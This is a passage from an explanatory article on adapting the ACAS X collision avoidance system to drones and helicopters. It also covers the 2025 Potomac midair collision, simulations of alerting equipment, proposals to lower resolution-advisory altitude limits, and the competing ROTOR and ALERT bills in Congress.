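In the regulators' public documents, Maggard describes the change only as a move from rules to "Optimized Resolution Logic", and ICAO's letter to its members presents ACAS X only as an alternative to existing systems. Katz and colleagues go further and call the change a significant step towards accepting more complex decision-making systems. But they expect neural networks to need new regulatory processes, and warn that deep reinforcement learning, which can train a policy without a grid, is often brittle and needs careful tuning before its logic is safe.

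## Adapting the method to drones and helicopters

According to the 2010 proposal, engineers would only have to update the models and rerun the computation when aircraft or airspace changed. Adapting the system to drones and helicopters has tested this claim. The designers have built three versions of ACAS X for aircraft that can't climb like an airliner: Xu for large drones, sXu for small ones, and Xr for helicopters and the air taxis now being developed.

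### Lower climb rates and turn advisories

According to Katz and colleagues, all three versions for drones and helicopters choose from a smaller set of vertical advisories than Xa does, with lower target rates. Engineers can handle that by changing the list of actions and recomputing the table. But an aircraft that climbs slowly needs longer to get out of the way, so the new versions also advise turns, given as a range of turn rates in degrees per second.

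When NASA researchers simulated Xr in millions of encounters, they limited the aircraft to a climb or descent of 1,000 ft/min and a turn of 3° per second. The table shows how long various manoeuvres take to clear the NMAC zone around a level intruder straight ahead at the same altitude. The times are for a pilot who responds at once, and they exclude the time needed to bank into a turn.

| Manoeuvre | Distance needed | Time |
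| --- | --- | --- |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | 100 ft up | 5.6 seconds |
| Climb at 1,000 ft/min | 100 ft up | 7.0 seconds |
| Climb at 500 ft/min | 100 ft up | 12.5 seconds |
| Turn at 3° per second, flying at 60 knots | 500 ft sideways | 14.0 seconds |
| Turn at 3° per second, flying at 110 knots | 500 ft sideways | 10.3 seconds |
| Turn at 3° per second, flying at 200 knots | 500 ft sideways | 7.6 seconds |

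At NASA's limits, a climb is quicker than a turn for an aircraft flying at 110 knots, but the turn would be quicker if the aircraft could climb at only 500 ft/min. Turns also remain available near the ground, where the system can't order a descent.

Turn advisories need their own table, with the seven state variables listed earlier, because a turn changes distance, bearing and relative heading together, and the logic can no longer combine them into tau.

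The system can issue a climb and a turn together. The vertical table assumes that the system does not control horizontal motion, and the horizontal table assumes that it does not control vertical motion, so a combined advisory breaks both assumptions. Only simulation can show how much this matters.

### Coordinating turns

Two aircraft that avoid each other vertically should always go in opposite directions, so a "do not climb" message is enough. Turns are harder to coordinate. Suppose two aircraft meet head-on at 110 knots and both turn right at 3° per second. After 10 seconds each has moved about 475 ft to its own right, so their paths are 950 ft apart. If one turns right and the other left, both move to the same side and stay on a collision course. When one aircraft is overtaking the other, they should turn in different directions. Katz and colleagues write that the best message is less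 clear for crossing paths.

Xu therefore has a separate coordination table. Engineers compute it from a second MDP, similar to the first, in which the actions are the messages "do not turn left" and "do not turn right". In flight, the aircraft with the lower transponder address looks up its own advisory in the main table and then the message to send in the coordination table. Xa has no such table, and engineers could not have produced it by rerunning the airliner computation with new numbers.

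### A smaller collision zone

Xu and Xr keep the usual NMAC definition of 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically. That zone is far too large for two small drones, which are only a few feet across and can pass 100 ft apart without much danger. For these pairs, sXu uses a zone of 50 ft horizontally and 15 ft vertically, but it keeps the larger zone for encounters with aircraft with people on board.

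In the MDP, the smaller zone changes only which states carry the NMAC cost. But a grid with altitude steps of 100 ft, like the one from 2011, can't represent a zone that extends 15 ft above and below the intruder, and an altitude report in steps of 100 ft gives little information about whether the drone is inside that zone.

### Sensors, pilots and standards

An airliner's collision avoidance system can rely on transponders because most of the aircraft it meets have one. Gliders and ultralights may not have one, and a drone has no pilot on board to look out for them. ACAS X can therefore also use measurements from radar or cameras, though Katz and colleagues note that such sensors can be difficult to model.

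Older collision avoidance systems must have at least one directional antenna, which is hard to fit on a small fuselage. Sagetech, an avionics company, tested Xr with an omnidirectional antenna in three flight-test events for the FAA. Each event included planned encounters and a flight near a busy airport.

The alerts also changed. NASA (2023) had pilots fly simulated aircraft with two Xr modes. One gives a TA and then an RA, as TCAS does. In the other, the first alert is "traffic, avoid", and the display marks the speeds, headings and vertical rates that would keep the aircraft well clear. An RA such as "turn right, turn right" follows only if that fails. Pilots in NASA's earlier simulations could take up to 19 seconds to respond to alerts like "traffic, avoid", so the logic has to issue them earlier than a collision warning.

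| Version | Aircraft | Advisories | Industry standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xa | Airliners | Vertical | DO-385, 2018 |
| Xu | Large drones | Vertical and turns | DO-386, 2020 |
| sXu | Small drones | Vertical and turns | DO-396, 2022 |
| Xr | Helicopters and air taxis | Vertical and turns | Still in development in early 2026 |

Work continues on adapting the drone versions to airport traffic, where aircraft fly close together on purpose. The news site AVweb reported in 2026 that Reliable Robotics, which develops uncrewed aircraft, had finished a series of FAA-funded flights around an airport in Hollister, California. The flights tested whether a system built on ACAS X gives remote pilots suitable alerts as they move from open airspace into airport traffic. The company has given the data to the committees that write the standards.

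As promised in 2010, engineers still write down a model and costs and let a computer find the advisories. But adapting the system took more work than that promise suggested. Adding turns required a new state, a new table and a new way to coordinate, and the antennas and pilots' displays also had to change. The helicopter version was still unfinished more than seven years after the first airliner standard.

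### The Potomac collision

On 29 January 2025, a regional jet operating as American Airlines Flight 5342 and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The NTSB (2026), the US board that investigates transport accidents, told the Senate that the jet's flight was uneventful until its final approach to Reagan National Airport, when the tower controller asked the crew to land on a different runway. The helicopter was flying south along the river on a published low-altitude route.

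NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) attributes the collision to failures in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management by the FAA and the Army. According to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*, the helicopter crew wore night-vision goggles, believed they had the jet in sight and were flying above the route's published altitude. A blocked radio transmission had kept them from hearing part of an instruction to pass behind the jet. Because the earlier layers of protection had failed, collision avoidance was the only one left.

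Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, reported the board's finding that the jet's TCAS issued a TA about 20 seconds before the collision. Pilots are trained not to manoeuvre on a TA alone. No RA followed because TCAS is designed not to issue one below 900 ft in a descent or 1,100 ft in a climb. According to AINonline's *NTSB Opens Hearing KDCA Midair Collision* (2025), the jet's last recorded height above the surface was 313 ft. At a typical approach descent rate of 760 ft/min, it would have been at about 570 ft when the TA sounded, already below the 900 ft limit.

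ACAS Xa has the same limits, which it applies as online costs. When the NTSB simulated the accident with Xa on the jet, the TA came 8 seconds earlier, but there was still no RA. The FAA's Suchy confirmed at the NTSB's hearing that neither system would have issued an RA unless the limits were lowered.

The helicopter had no integrated traffic alerting system. The Air Current (2025), reporting on the hearing, cites Suchy's finding that a prototype of Xr would have given the helicopter's crew a traffic advisory about 73 seconds before the collision. Wagner adds that Xr cut the simulated risk of a near mid-air collision by more than 50%, with no change to the jet's TCAS.

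Investigators also simulated a simpler remedy, ADS-B In, which receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast through ADS-B Out. It shows traffic and can announce it aloud, but it doesn't tell the pilot how to avoid it. According to an NTSB letter to Congress, the first alert the jet's crew would have heard was "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending." Ryan (2026), in *NTSB*, gives the time of the corresponding alert for the helicopter.

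| Equipment | Aircraft | First alert before the collision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TCAS II, as fitted | Jet | about 20 seconds |
| ACAS Xa, simulated | Jet | about 28 seconds |
| ADS-B In, simulated | Jet | 59 seconds |
| ADS-B In, simulated | Helicopter | 48 seconds |
| Prototype ACAS Xr, simulated | Helicopter | 73 seconds |

An early alert helps only if the crew acts on it. The helicopter crew already believed they were watching the jet, and a TA might have made them look again or might have seemed to confirm what they saw. The 50% reduction is a better measure than the 73 seconds, but it still leaves up to half the risk. Wagner's presentation doesn't include the number of simulated encounters or the assumed pilot response.

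An Army officer told the hearing that the Army planned to start installing Xr on its helicopters in 2027 if Congress provided the money.

### What lower limits would cost

Wagner also reported that lowering the limit for RAs to 300 ft in a simulation of Xa cut the risk of an NMAC by more than 90%. Changing the limit requires changing only a few numbers in the online costs. The designers of TCAS had set the limit high to avoid unnecessary alerts during take-off and landing, but neither Wagner's presentation nor NASA's later study of the question gives a rate of unnecessary alerts with lower limits.

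For a jet descending at 760 ft/min, the present limit blocks RAs for the last 71 seconds before touchdown. A limit of 500 ft would cut that to 39 seconds, and 300 ft to 24 seconds. The choice between these two lower limits might have mattered in the Potomac collision. At that descent rate, the jet would have passed through 500 ft about 15 seconds before the collision. That is the shortest warning time for a TCAS RA, so a 500 ft limit might have taken effect just as an RA became due.

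Pilots are also least likely to follow RAs at low altitude. Suchy told the hearing that pilots comply with 65% of climb RAs above 2,000 ft but only 30% below it, perhaps because they can see the other aircraft. If a simulation in which pilots always obey shows a 90% reduction in risk, the reduction would be only about 27% with real pilots who obey 30% of the time. In the earlier one-step example, the drop in compliance from 65% to 30% raises the risk at which an alert is worth issuing from about 1.9% to 4.2%.

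The committee that maintains the ACAS X standard set up a team to study low-altitude RAs. *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop* (Rorie and Sadler, 2026) gave the team the views of 12 airline and business jet pilots, who discussed 11 scenarios with NASA researchers in online sessions. The proposal under discussion would lower the altitude limit for RAs to 500 ft on approach and 400 ft on departure.

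All 12 pilots wanted lower limits, as long as unnecessary RAs did not increase drastically. Of the 11 who suggested a figure for approaches, seven chose 500 ft. In the good-visibility approach scenarios, the pilots rated their workload about 8% higher with the proposed limits, but said that a real collision threat would outweigh the extra workload. Several worried about unwanted alerts, and the group thought that losing trust in the system would be "a disaster".

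The pilots also identified a fault in the present design. In one scenario, a climb RA sounds at 950 ft and disappears as the aircraft descends through 900 ft. A crew could take the silence to mean the danger has passed. The researchers showed an alternative in which the RA stays active below 900 ft, and pilots recommended it.

The study doesn't show how many unnecessary alerts pilots would accept, because every scenario showed a real threat. The researchers had also presented the sessions as a response to the Potomac crash, which they say made the pilots especially aware of the benefits. They recommend simulations with pilots at the controls if the committee wants to go further.

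### The bills in Congress

After the accident, the NTSB recommended an ACAS X mandate for the first time, according to The Air Current. It asked the FAA to require the system on new aircraft that must now carry TCAS, to require airlines to retrofit existing ones, and to require Xr on all rotorcraft in the airspace around the busiest airports once the standard exists. It also repeated a recommendation, first made in 2008, to require ADS-B In on every aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out.

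Two rival bills address different parts of this list. The ROTOR Act, which the Senate passed unanimously in December 2025, focuses on ADS-B In. According to AVweb's *Pilot Union, NTSB Chair Push Back on House ALERT Act*, its main requirement is that any aircraft that must have ADS-B Out must also have ADS-B In with traffic alerts by the end of 2031. The ROTOR Act was probably also the pending bill mentioned earlier that would press the FAA to plan for ACAS X.

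Under the House's ALERT Act as introduced, the FAA would evaluate lower limits for Xa, and a committee of industry and labour representatives would recommend which aircraft should carry it. The FAA would also have to work with the standards body to finish the Xr standard by 31 December 2026, and a second committee would consider requiring Xr on civil helicopters near the busiest airports.

The NTSB compared the bill with its own recommendations and objected that these provisions called for evaluation and advice instead of the requirements it had asked for, and that the Xr provision left out military aircraft. Its staff also feared that the detailed instructions on Xa alerts could hinder the system's introduction. The NTSB objected most strongly to the ADS-B In section, which covered fewer aircraft than it had recommended and required only that their equipment be "capable" of receiving the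 broadcasts.

The House voted on the ROTOR Act in February 2026 under a procedure that needs a two-thirds majority. CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* reports that it failed by one vote after the Pentagon withdrew its support over the requirements for military aircraft. The next month, a House committee approved an amended ALERT Act by 62 votes to 0. AVweb's *House Committee Advances ALERT Act* sets out how the main groups responded:

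- The NTSB said that the new text properly addressed its recommendations.
- The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which represents private pilots, supported the bill. It allows portable ADS-B In receivers as an alternative to installed equipment.
- The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the airline pilots' union, didn't oppose the bill but would not support it without a full set of ADS-B In equipment for commercial aircraft, including traffic alerts and collision avoidance.

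ALPA had backed the ROTOR Act from the start. Its position also fits ACAS X, which uses ADS-B to improve its tracking. ALPA's *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026) describes the NTSB's recommended move to ACAS X as a way to warn pilots more quickly and accurately.

The House later passed the ALERT Act, and negotiators spent months on a compromise. Meanwhile, the FAA had not said whether it would require ADS-B In on its own authority. In September 2026, the NTSB rated 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to the board's recommendations unacceptable.

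On 17 November 2026, Senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell announced an agreement in principle that includes ADS-B In requirements but leaves the military provisions open (Walsh 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*). Cruz hoped to pass the bill by the end of the year. By early December, lawmakers had not settled the military terms, and the Army had postponed resuming helicopter training near DCA, according to AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*. It is unclear whether the final bill will keep the ALERT Act's provisions on ACAS X.
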